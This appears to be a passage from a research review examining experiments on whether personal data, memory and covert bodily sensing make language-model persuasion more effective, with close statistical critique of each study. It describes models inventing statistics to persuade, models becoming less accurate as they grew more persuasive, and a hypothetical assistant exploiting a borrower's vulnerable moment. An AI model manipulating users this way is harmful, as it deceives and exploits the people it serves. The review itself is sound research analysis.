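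Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tried to predict whether a comment would persuade a particular user. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change it. Their system first writes a question about the user that the post leaves open, such as whether the user values individual autonomy over collective benefit in health care. It then finds relevant posts and comments in the user's history and condenses them into a short profile. A language model reads the profile, the post and a comment, and predicts whether the comment earned a delta. The researchers trained the system to prefer questions and profiles that led to correct predictions.

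For Llama 3.3, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. But F1 also depends on how readily a model answers yes. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 50%. The profile raised Llama's AUC only from 65% to 68%. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, AUC fell from 64% to 63%.

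A higher AUC would not necessarily help a persuader choose an argument either. A model could improve its score by recognizing users who award deltas easily, without identifying which arguments would persuade them. The version without a profile also had some personal information, because it could read the post in which the user explained their opinion.

### What a chatbot learns without a profile

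A chatbot can get similar information by asking. The formula treats a generic message as a fixed text, but a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about a user can adapt to each answer. In a conversation, *m* has to stand for a strategy, including what to ask and how to respond to each possible reply. A chatbot that uses the same strategy with everyone can still give different people different arguments.

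Suppose a chatbot without a profile asks one question, and the answer lets it sort people into the two groups with 80% accuracy. It will average 8.7 points, compared with 8 if it knew nothing about anyone. If a profile raises its accuracy to 90%, the average becomes 9.1, so the profile adds 0.4 points. An experiment that compares chatbots with and without a profile therefore measures what stored data adds to a conversation. That difference can be close to zero even when the chatbot's success depends heavily on what people tell it.

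An assistant with no memory could ask the borrower what other debts she has and how secure her income is. Her answers would cover most of what the saved notes contain and would be more up to date. But she would be less likely to mention that she had been lying awake over the rent.

It is less clear whether conversation persuades better than a good fixed text. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites doorstep canvassing that durably changed attitudes to transgender rights and immigration. But in the experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither customized messages nor conversations with the model were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

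### Timing, targets and trust

The calculations so far cover only the choice of what to say. Personal data can also help a persuader find a vulnerable moment, choose whom to approach or gain someone's trust. The formula leaves these out unless *m* includes the timing, the target and the relationship as well as the words.

Suppose a lender's offer raises a borrower's chance of applying by 2 percentage points on an ordinary afternoon, and by 6 on the night after she misses her rent. The wording is the same both times, so comparing tailored and generic wording would show no gain. The gain appears if *m* means a text sent at a particular time, because only a persuader who knows her situation can pick that night. Survey experiments rarely measure this effect, since participants see the message whenever they happen to take the survey. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that the same ad worked about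 equally well throughout the 2016 campaign, but the date in a campaign is a poor guide to whether a particular viewer is having a bad night.

Data can help a persuader choose whom to approach, even if everyone approached gets the same message. In the worked example, a persuader who can reach only half of the population could send A to the first group and move those people by 10 points on average, compared with 8 points for people chosen at random. *Political influence through microtargeting* finds, in a formal model of campaigning, that a politician may do best by targeting her own weak supporters and her opponent's strong ones. Targeting can also serve purposes other than winning people over, such as discouraging them from voting. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, tried to lower turnout among Black Americans in 2016 and reached them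 on Facebook through interests such as "Malcolm X".

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) warns that an average over the whole electorate can hide such effects. If a campaign reached 5% of voters and lowered their turnout by 4 points, overall turnout would fall by only 0.2 points.

Trust affects every message. Suppose that after a year of good advice, people respond 50% more strongly to anything their assistant recommends. Message A would then move the two groups by 15 and 9 points, and B would move them by 7.5 and 13.5. The best generic message would average 12 points instead of 8, and perfect tailoring would average 14.25. A researcher who compared tailored with generic advice among these users would report a gain of 2.25 points. The 4 points that trust added to the best generic message would count as part of the generic effect, even if the assistant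 had earned that trust by remembering what its users told it.

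## Experiments in which personal data made models more persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data can make a language model more persuasive. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States and held 600 debates of about ten minutes each. They randomly varied whether a participant's opponent was another person or GPT-4, whether the opponent received personal information about the participant, and whether people tend to have weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic. This gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

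The personal information was six answers from a survey that participants had just filled in: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives examples of topics on which people held weak opinions (keeping the penny in circulation), moderate ones (using animals in research) and strong ones (considering race in college admissions). The software then assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of their own view, and they wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion before rating the proposition again. GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences per stage and, when it had the participant's details, to use them "astutely" to find more convincing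 arguments.

Salvi and colleagues measured how much participants agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, given how much they had agreed before it. They reported changes in the odds of higher agreement compared with debates between two people without personal data. The last column below converts these changes into percentages for a hypothetical case in which 40% of people who debate another person end up above a certain point on the agreement scale.

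| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | Share above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without data | baseline | | 40% |
| Person with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 36% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 45% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 55% |

Only GPT-4 with data differed significantly from the baseline. GPT-4 without data had a small lead that could easily be due to chance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies of this question and also found insufficient evidence that models and people differ in persuasiveness overall.

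The gain from personalization is the difference between GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without it, not the 81.2% figure. The odds with data are about 1.49 times the odds without it, or 55% against 45% in the invented case. Salvi and colleagues report a P value of 0.04 for this comparison, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 if the data had no effect. That P value implies a 95% interval from almost no gain to slightly more than double the odds.

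The paper's claim that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it is too confident for a result from 150 people in each group that only just reached significance. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also gave GPT-4 data about individual readers and found no significant gain in persuasiveness.

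People with access to the same six facts did no better than people without them, and may have done worse. They had to read the profile and work out how to use it under time pressure, so this is weak evidence about what a professional campaigner could do with it. The human debaters might also have argued weakly because the software assigned sides at random, and some had to defend a position they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked this by counting only human debaters who argued for what they already believed, and GPT-4 with personal data still did better than them (+122.8%, though with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%).

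The experiment had no control group that skipped the debate, so it can't show how far any opponent moved people in absolute terms. In every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued. Earlier research had found that people often harden their views by expressing them. The experiment may therefore have partly measured how well an opponent counteracted this effect, which wouldn't arise if a user simply asked an assistant whether to take out a loan.

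It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues measured the length, readability, emotional tone, pronouns and analytical language of the arguments. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people did, but its style was almost the same with and without the data. They suspect that the data instead affected which issues GPT-4 raised, though they call the question still very open. In a debate about school uniforms, it might have brought up the cost of clothes with someone out of work and discipline with an older conservative.

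The gain may also depend on the topic. Where people held strong opinions, personalized GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was 64.2% and no longer statistically significant. But each of these conditions had only 50 debates, and the confidence interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%, so the experiment doesn't show that strong opinions protect people from tailored arguments.

### What the 64.4% figure means

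Salvi and colleagues also report their main result as a percentage. When personalized GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The debates had no winners, so this figure is not a win rate, nor is it the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed.

The 64.4% figure is the chance that a participant who debated personalized GPT-4 ended up agreeing more with their opponent than a similar participant who debated a person, leaving out ties. Many such pairs will tie on a five-point scale. If 40 out of 100 pairs tied, the participant who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 39 pairs, and the one who debated a person would agree more in about 21. The figure is the odds ratio in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644, so it isn't additional evidence.

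Even other researchers can leave out the condition about ties when they report this result. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) says that GPT-4 with demographic data out-persuaded a human "in roughly two-thirds of trials". The 64.4% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because it compares GPT-4 with data to a human without data. On the same scale, where 50% is an even contest, the same conversion gives about 55% for GPT-4 without data against a human, and about 60% for GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without it.

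### Messages matched to personality

Other researchers have asked models to write single messages aimed at a personality type. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, began with simple prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They showed participants an ad for extraverts beside one for introverts, asked which was more effective, then measured the participants' personalities with a questionnaire.

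More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. In the first experiment, with 120 people, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards that ad by 0.40 standard deviations. The figure was 0.29 when the experiment was repeated with 471 people, and 0.19 in a third experiment with ads for Nike sneakers. Openness also predicted preferences in all three experiments, but agreeableness did not in any of them. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

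The researchers had less consistent results with other traits and subjects. Appeals for climate action that invoked loyalty, fairness or authority worked better on people who shared the value invoked, but appeals to purity or care did not. Messages about exercise, tailored to whether people focus on gaining benefits or avoiding harm, had no significant effect.

All of these experiments compared a matching message with a mismatched one, or compared messages written for different values. They show that people can recognize an ad that suits them, but not that such an ad would outperform a good generic one. They also measured opinions of the ads rather than of the phone, the sneakers or climate policy.

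To get closer to measuring behaviour, Matz and colleagues then asked people how much they would hypothetically pay or give. When 192 participants saw the iPhone ads one after another, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted than others said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. In a similar test with climate speeches, liberals said they would give about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians who used arguments suited to liberals.

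The effect on stated spending did not replicate in a stricter, preregistered experiment, whose plan the researchers had published in advance. Each of the 320 participants saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but they were not willing to pay or donate significantly more. Extraverts would pay more for the phone whichever ad they saw. The earlier effect may have depended on participants seeing several ads and comparing them.

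The final experiment came closer to testing whether personalized ads persuade better than the best generic ad. Matz and colleagues invited 297 earlier participants back, took each person's most distinctive trait from their old questionnaire, and had ChatGPT use it to write them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for sneakers. They compared these with ads written without any information about the reader, and they present the comparison as further evidence for personalization. However, they assigned each participant one of five generic ads at random instead of first finding the best one, which could have made the gain look larger than it was. They used only one trait because, in early tests with a fuller profile, ChatGPT tended to list the traits' implications one by one instead of combining them.

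Political ads show a similar pattern with smaller effects. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had a language model score real Facebook ads by how much they should appeal to people high in openness. In studies of 440 and 804 British participants, people rated an ad as less persuasive the further its score was from their own openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. Matching the version to the person's openness had no significant effect with GPT-3's ads (P = 0.057). It had a significant effect with ChatGPT's ads, but the coefficient was less than half that for the real ads.

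Simchon and colleagues estimate from a simulation that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They point out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But "persuaded" means only that a person's rating of the ad crossed the midpoint of the scale. Participants also saw only the high-openness and low-openness versions of the rewritten ads, so the study doesn't show whether either was more persuasive than the original wording.

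A newer experiment has a more serious problem with its comparison. Meguellati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone ads aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism, then showed each of 400 people one ad written by either the model or a human. After seeing the model's openness ad, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for others. For the neuroticism ad, people high in neuroticism gave a lower rating than others (3.77 compared with 4.15), though this difference was not significant.

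Both comparisons are between different kinds of people who saw the same ad. People who enjoy novelty may be more interested in a new phone, and an experiment can't assign personality at random. When participants later chose among all four ads, 58% picked one of the two openness ads, so these may just have been better ads. Matched ads by the model and by human writers did equally well, but the study had no generic ad to compare them with. In the paper's second study, newer models made ads without any data about the reader, and 59.1% of participants preferred these to ads made by people.

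### Tailored messages against generic ones

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a bonus of 10 cents among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and human writers wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody else. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

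In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent per post. Because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, this result doesn't show that tailoring would increase the total amount people give.

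The second experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it appears, because Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment and replaced only the human ones. The original human posts were by behavioural scientists writing for groups they mostly didn't belong to, while the new ones were by ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. They think tailoring helped the second time because the writers were more like their readers. If so, the improvement came from people who understood their audience rather than from the model's use of four facts. However, the difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped was not statistically significant.

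Participants' ratings of the posts also followed a different pattern from their donations. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its falsely tailored posts 4.55. These ratings suggest that a fundraiser would gain nothing from even a perfect profile and would be harmed by a wrong one. But judging by donations to human and AI posts combined, a correct profile would raise more money and a wrong one would lose very little. The donations are more useful evidence for a fundraiser because they are the outcome that matters. However, the false profiles in this study were wrong about nearly everything, while real profiles are more often partly right.

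Personal data adds less persuasive power when the generic message is also delivered in conversation. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Depending on the group, the chatbot received the participant's demographics, their perception of the food's risks, both, or neither. Average attitudes across all four groups rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Attitudes rose 0.19 points more when the chatbot had both kinds of information than when it had neither (P = 0.03). Demographics alone added 0.06 points and risk perceptions alone added 0.11, but neither gain was significant.

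Every participant in this experiment began by telling the chatbot their main concern about genetically modified food, so even the generic chatbot had some personal information. In every condition, someone worried about damage to ecosystems got an answer about ecosystems. This may be why adding a summary of the person's risk perceptions made so little difference. The one significant gain is also uncertain, because Xi and colleagues tested three kinds of personalization, and a common correction for three tests would require a P value below about 0.017.

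The study reports that combined personalization helped only among people who already saw the food as fairly safe. The gain was 0.26 points in that group and a non-significant 0.16 points among people who were more worried. The difference between the two gains is 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could well be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that tailoring works only on people who are already sympathetic.

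Headsets, watches and earbuds can measure a user's body during a conversation, which gives a chatbot personal data it could not get by asking. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list. In some conversations, the software secretly gave the chatbot a summary of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone.

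Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. After they learned about it, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Fatigue or familiarity might explain the change, though, because disclosure always came halfway through the session. Across all conversations, before and after disclosure, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved in that direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

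These are large effects from a very small study, and only the chatbot with the signals was also instructed to think about the participant's state of mind. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of their comparisons when a model had the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the signals alone. The model therefore needed both the signals and the instruction to adapt visibly, but adapting visibly does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals, and people may simply find a chatbot more persuasive when it makes statements. Wei and colleagues did not test a chatbot with the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate, which would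 have shown whether it mattered that the data belonged to the participant.

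## Experiments in which personal data added little, and why the results differ

Experiments with far more participants than Salvi and colleagues' study have found little or no gain from personal data. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts report a preregistered experiment with 8,587 people, who answered questions about their demographics and politics. A web application put the answers into a prompt for GPT-4, which wrote each person a message about one of four political issues. In their example, the message for a 28-year-old liberal woman with a college degree and no religion would be very different from the message for a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished only high school.

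Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's messages changed people's opinions, but they found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between its tailored and generic messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they point out that they tested only one model with one style of prompt, so their result may be a lower bound on what models can do with personal data. The University of Oxford's announcement (2024) suggests a possible reason for the result: even leading models could not always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. A model that can't predict what older religious conservatives think about an issue has little basis for tailoring a message to them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it.

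Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for customized messages.

### The largest experiment

A non-significant result does not rule out a small gain from personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect one. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

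The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained them further, on data that included participants' ratings and explanations along with nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, to take all of this information into account. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction.

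Without personalization, the conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personal data added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is only about 5% of the effect without personalization, and it may fade. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the gain from personal data shrank at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would be left.

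These results partly address the concern about testing only one model and one prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested many models and trained some of them to use personal data persuasively, and the gain was still small. But the most advanced models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use the same data better.

The choice of persuasion strategy mattered much more. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. The most basic prompt, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.34 points, while one that told it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points. The difference is about five times the gain from personal data, and achieving it requires no information about the recipient.

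Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the basic prompt. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Matz and colleagues had more success with some moral appeals but did not compare them with a message full of facts.

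Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. At that rate, the total effect of personal data was about the same as that of one and a half extra claims. The comparison is rough because the strategies differed in more than the number of claims. The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. Where prompting and training made the models more persuasive, they also made the models less accurate.

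### Debates, flood barriers and shares

Smaller experiments have produced more varied results. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini on topics such as whether to limit space tourism. Each participant read two fixed arguments and had four debates, in which the model used different strategies. In the debate where the model knew the participant's age, gender, profession, education, country and Big Five scores, it moved people by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.78 in a simple debate without this information.

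The margin of error around each figure was about 0.46 points, so the personal data may have helped, hurt or made no difference. In the transcripts, when the model had personal data, it used much of its reply to sympathize with participants and repeat their opinions back to them, which left less space for arguments.

The most persuasive debates, at 1.15 points, combined personal data with invented statistics. One copy of the model proposed how to appeal to the participant, a second invented statistics to support that approach, and a third wrote the reply. Invented statistics without personal data moved people by only 0.82 points. Personal data may therefore help a model choose which facts to present or invent. But the combined version also let the model plan privately before it answered, which might have improved its arguments even without personal data.

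Two studies from 2026 examined advice rather than politics. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city with worsening floods. Experts had assessed a proposed system of automatic barriers and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

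The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For half the participants, it also said it would tailor its explanations to their background, then drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers separately varied whether its tone was neutral or warm, and the warm version included praise and emojis.

When the assistant's tone was neutral, tailoring made it less persuasive. The tailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the untailored version did. When the tone was warm, the estimates imply that tailoring lowered confidence by about 4 more points, but the warm, tailored assistant was still no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one. Neither tailoring nor tone detectably affected decisions. With every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

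Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the harm from tailoring was no longer significant. That adjustment can't show whether length was the cause, because the tailoring had changed the length.

By contrast, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a large effect on one outcome. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers had chosen them so that any order was defensible. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking that the software had picked from the six possible ones without regard to the participant's own.

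For half of the participants, the researchers gave the model each person's age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values. They told it to connect every reply to at least one concrete fact about the participant's life. For example, it used income and household to explain what was at stake, and age to discuss how long the person could wait for a return. The researchers also adapted the model's style to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on those participants' rankings.

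Among participants whose circumstances the model knew, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Most of the additional movement was towards the model's ranking. The odds of moving further in that direction were about twice as high when the model had the data (interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Participants whose circumstances it knew also felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy.

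The result is especially relevant to assistants that give financial advice. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and save "financial memories". But participants in the experiment only ranked companies, and persuading someone to move their savings is harder.

### Why the results differ

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, can't settle the disagreement because only one of its 12 comparisons between models and people, the one from Salvi and colleagues, involved personal data. The comparisons came from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Experiments that compared a model's tailored messages only with its own generic ones didn't qualify, although that comparison measures what the data add. The average difference in persuasiveness between models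 and people was 0.02 standard deviations, and results varied a great deal between studies. The meta-analysis also raises the possibility that personalization made models look more persuasive in recent studies, but a single comparison can't support this.

The individual experiments are more useful for finding out why the results differ. They varied in what the model knew about participants and in what the generic version could use without a profile.

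| Experiment | Personal data added | What the generic version had | Effect of adding the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Arguments for a side assigned to the participant | Odds of higher agreement 49% higher |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Nothing about the participant | No significant gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | What the participant said in conversation | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |
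| Timm and colleagues | Demographics and personality | Initial opinion and arguments for it | 0.30 points less on a seven-point scale, well within the margin of error |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | The participant's questions | About 7 points less in a neutral tone, 4 more in a warm one |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, finances, household and values | The participant's ranking and reasons | 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% |

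Some apparent gains from personalization come from the lack of a comparison with unpersonalized answers. Yazan and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues looked back over three political experiments in which every chatbot personalized its answers to some extent, personalization seemed to be the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which one group received unpersonalized answers, and found no significant difference. That experiment tested this explanation directly and supported it, but a missing comparison can't explain the result of Salvi and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with and without personal data.

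#### Chance

Chance could explain much of the gap between the results of Salvi and colleagues and those of the largest experiment. The two studies used different scales, but their results can be roughly converted. Suppose that people who start with the same opinion end up with opinions that have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. A gain of 0.43 points, as in the largest experiment, would then raise the odds of higher agreement by about 5%. Salvi and colleagues estimated an increase of 49%, or about 3.3 points, so the difference in scales can't explain the disagreement. But the interval around their estimate starts at about 2%, so their result is compatible with a true increase of only 5%.

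Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. In an experiment as precise as the one by Salvi and colleagues, an estimated gain would have to be about 46% or more to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 5%, about one such experiment in 20 would reach that threshold, and its estimate would be at least nine times the true gain.

Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. In their working paper, Salvi and colleagues adjusted for differences in all six personal characteristics, and the effects hardly changed. Chance is also a poor explanation for the rankings of companies. The increase in how many people changed their minds was highly significant (P < 0.001), though a repeat with more participants would make the size of the effect more certain.

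#### Short replies

In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had only one or two sentences per stage. Personal data may help a model choose its argument carefully when it has room for so few. In a conversation lasting several minutes, a model can try several arguments and will probably find the one that works on a given person, even without their profile.

The largest experiment fits this explanation, because one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to focus on information. The experiment with hidden heart-rate data also fits, because Wei and colleagues limited the chatbot to two sentences at a time and found a gain. However, none of these researchers varied both reply length and the use of personal data in the same experiment. The explanation is therefore a conjecture, and both positive studies were small enough that chance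 could have produced the same pattern.

#### Debates and chatbots that already adapt

The debate format alone doesn't seem to be enough to make personal data useful, since Timm and colleagues also used debates and found no gain. It may matter that their participants defended their own opinions, while Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random. Someone arguing against their own view gives an opponent few clues about what they believe. Six facts about that person might then give GPT-4 information that was missing from the debate. This, too, is conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by assigning some participants to argue for their own views and others to argue against their own views, with and without personal data in each case.

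More generally, a chatbot given no personal data can still learn from what people tell it, which leaves less for a profile to add. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. Those extra 3.6 points are about eight times the gain from personal data. Some of the advantage probably came from the model responding to what participants said, but a conversation also gives it more time and room for facts.

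Two results show that this can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts used fixed messages, so their generic version couldn't adapt to anyone, and personal data made no detectable difference. Rahman and colleagues gave even the generic version each participant's ranking and reasons, but personal data still had a large effect on the final rankings.

#### What the researchers measured

Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence that the result depends on which outcome is measured, because they measured two outcomes in the same people. Participants ranked the companies and also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each one. After the conversation, ratings of the company the model favoured most had risen relative to the one it favoured least, by 27.6 points among participants whose circumstances were included in the model's information and 27.4 points among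 the others. On these ratings alone, personal data appeared to make no difference.

Both results could be correct. If someone rates two companies at 68 and 66, a shift of a few points can reverse their order. If many participants were that close to a tie, such shifts could change many rankings while barely affecting the average rating. A moderate gain in ratings could also have gone unnoticed, because the margin of error around the 0.2-point difference, calculated from the spread of the answers, is about 10 points.

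In the flood experiment, by contrast, tailoring affected people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions about the budget. Similarly, after Wei and colleagues revealed that the chatbot could read bodily signals, participants rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. One participant said that the chatbot's points were valid but that their own opinion had been too strong to change. The reasons for these well-documented differences are still conjectural.

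For the borrower, the decision to apply for the loan matters more than her rating of the offer. If she is almost evenly undecided about applying, even a small gain in persuasiveness from personal data could change what she does. An experiment that reports only an average would not show how many people are similarly undecided.

#### Thin or irrelevant data

Another possibility is that researchers have given models the wrong information. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz as arguing that tailoring to demographics won't help if people care little about those characteristics, and that personality or moral values would be more useful. The results don't follow this pattern closely. Salvi and colleagues found a gain with six simple facts, whereas Timm and colleagues added personality scores and found none. Rahman and colleagues included values, but they added all the information at once, so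 we can't tell which part worked.

The six facts in the debates also contained little information about who was persuadable. In the working paper, political affiliation was the only one that significantly predicted how much participants came to agree with their opponents. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of greater agreement (interval 6% to 141%). This difference doesn't show which argument would work better on a Republican.

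Whether the facts bear on the decision may matter more. A hobby can make an explanation of flood barriers easier to follow, but it is no reason to reject a budget. Income and age are reasons to prefer one investment to another. An assistant that explained interest rates to the borrower through warehouse work would be using her data much as the flood assistant did, while one that pointed out that her contract ends in June would be using it as the investment assistant did. Rahman and colleagues mention relevance as a possible reason for the mixed results in earlier research, but no experiment here compared relevant and irrelevant facts for the same decision.

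In all six experiments in the table, the data were also limited to participants' answers to questions asked for the study, mostly about stable characteristics such as age, politics or occupation. The largest experiment also asked people to explain their views on the issue, and still found only a small gain. But people's reasons for a political opinion can easily come up in the conversation itself. None of these experiments gave a model months of less obvious details about one person, such as the borrower's missed rent and her sleepless night.

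## What memory and long acquaintance add

Months of conversation could give the borrower's assistant more leverage over her than a survey form would. Its notes may show what she wants and when she is least able to resist an offer. She may trust it because it gave her good advice about her credit cards, and she may have grown attached to it. It may also have made dozens of small suggestions and recorded which ones she followed.

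The notes and the record are personal data, but trust and attachment are changes in the borrower that could make even generic advice more persuasive.

### What people tell an assistant that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of giving a model memory of past conversations and giving it questionnaire data. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, updated after each day. For another, it received a description based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life, habits and personality. For a control group, it had no information from earlier days or the questionnaire.

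Memory seems to have led participants to reveal somewhat more personal information. The number of disclosures in their messages rose from day to day in every group, but about 60% faster with memory than in the control group. Over the whole study, the count averaged 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than others did, so they may have revealed more without noticing.

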